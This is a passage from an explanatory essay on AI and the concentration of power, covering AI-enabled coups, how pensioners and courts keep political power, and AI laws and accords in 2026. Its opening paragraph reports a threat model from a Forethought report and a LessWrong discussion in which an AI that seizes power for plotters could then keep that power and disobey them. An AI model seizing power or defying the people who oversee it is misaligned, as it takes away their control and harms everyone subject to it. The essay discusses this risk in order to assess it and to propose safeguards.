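The plotters would have to trust the AI that seized power for them. A comment on *AI-enabled coups*, a LessWrong discussion of Forethought's report, argues that the plotters would make it very easy for the AI to keep power, because they couldn't easily use people to control it. That risk should deter cautious plotters, but reckless ones might go ahead, and everyone else would be no better off if the AI then disobeyed. Forethought also says that all three dangers require AI far more capable than what existed in April 2025, which leaves some time for precautions. The first two also require institutions such as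 armies and governments to adopt the AI, but a few people who kept the most capable AI to themselves wouldn't have to wait for that. The report recommends that armies buy AI from several suppliers and that no single person control enough of it to stage a coup.

How likely any of this is remains a matter of judgement. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) describes a world in which AI concentrates the economy and breaks democratic institutions, but he calls it a tail risk, an unlikely extreme, and thinks AI might instead bring abundance and unprecedented freedom.

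### How people without economic power keep political power

Pensioners are the clearest case of people who remain powerful after they stop working. Most earn no wages and few could fight, but they vote. In the 2020 American election, 76 percent of citizens aged 65 to 74 voted, compared with 51 percent of those aged 18 to 24. In 2024 the British government took a winter fuel payment away from about ten million pensioners. It restored the payment to most of them the next year, after months of protest and bad local election results.

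The workers who pay for pensions, however, expect to receive them one day, and many have parents who already do. A small class that owned an automated economy might have no such reason to support payments to everybody else. Votes also protect pensioners less when the money comes from someone who doesn't need those votes. After 2010, for example, Greek governments repeatedly cut pensions because foreign lenders demanded it.

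Courts can also protect people who have no economic leverage. In 1970 the US Supreme Court ruled that a state couldn't cut off someone's welfare benefits without first holding a hearing. States complied even though the recipients had nothing to bargain with. But courts have no troops, so their rulings depend on officials to carry them out and on other powerful people to object when officials refuse.

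Rival elites have good reasons to object. Suppose each of the five owner households from the first example has 20, and one of them could try to seize everything. If all five were equally likely to win, each would have a one-in-five chance of 100, which is worth 20 minus the cost of the fight, so all five are better off with a court that protects what they have. But if one household gained AI that raised its chance of winning to half, the attempt would be worth 50 to it, and it would no longer have a selfish reason to respect the court. Forethought similarly argues that even the most powerful leaders should want safeguards now, while none of them knows who would win.

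Rules can protect owners from one another without protecting anyone else. Under apartheid, South African courts enforced contracts and property rights for the white minority while most people had no vote. That system depended on black workers, whose strikes helped to end it. A small class with machines instead of workers could keep such a system going without facing strikes by workers.

### What governments did in 2026

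American states have passed binding laws on AI, while the federal government has mostly relied on voluntary promises. California's law on the most advanced AI came into force on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. Fines are capped at $1 million per violation. At its revenue rate in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic would take in that much in about eight minutes. New York's similar law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

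States have had to defend their right to pass AI laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI rules from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the companies, which included Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court. This agreement between a government and owners needed no vote in Congress, and either side can easily abandon it.

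The European Union has a binding AI law, but in July 2026 it postponed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 and August 2028. These duties cover many uses of AI in policing and the courts, where human judgement now limits what a state can do. The law exempts military AI. California's and New York's laws apply to developers, and the accord covers companies' internal arrangements. So none of these measures limits how many automated soldiers one person may command.

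Opinion polls suggest that voters would support stricter rules. In a Pew Research Center survey from June 2025, half of American adults said they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and 10 percent were more excited than concerned. In a Gallup survey that spring, 80 percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed AI development. Both polls are more than a year old, but given the opposition to data centres in 2026, there is little reason to think that people have become less worried.

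In Texas, the governor who had paused data centres lost in November to an opponent who promised a longer pause. Voters had many other reasons to choose between them, and people worried about AI don't always vote on it, so the result can't show how much AI mattered. But the governor had to leave office because more people voted for the opponent, regardless of how much those people contributed to the state's output.
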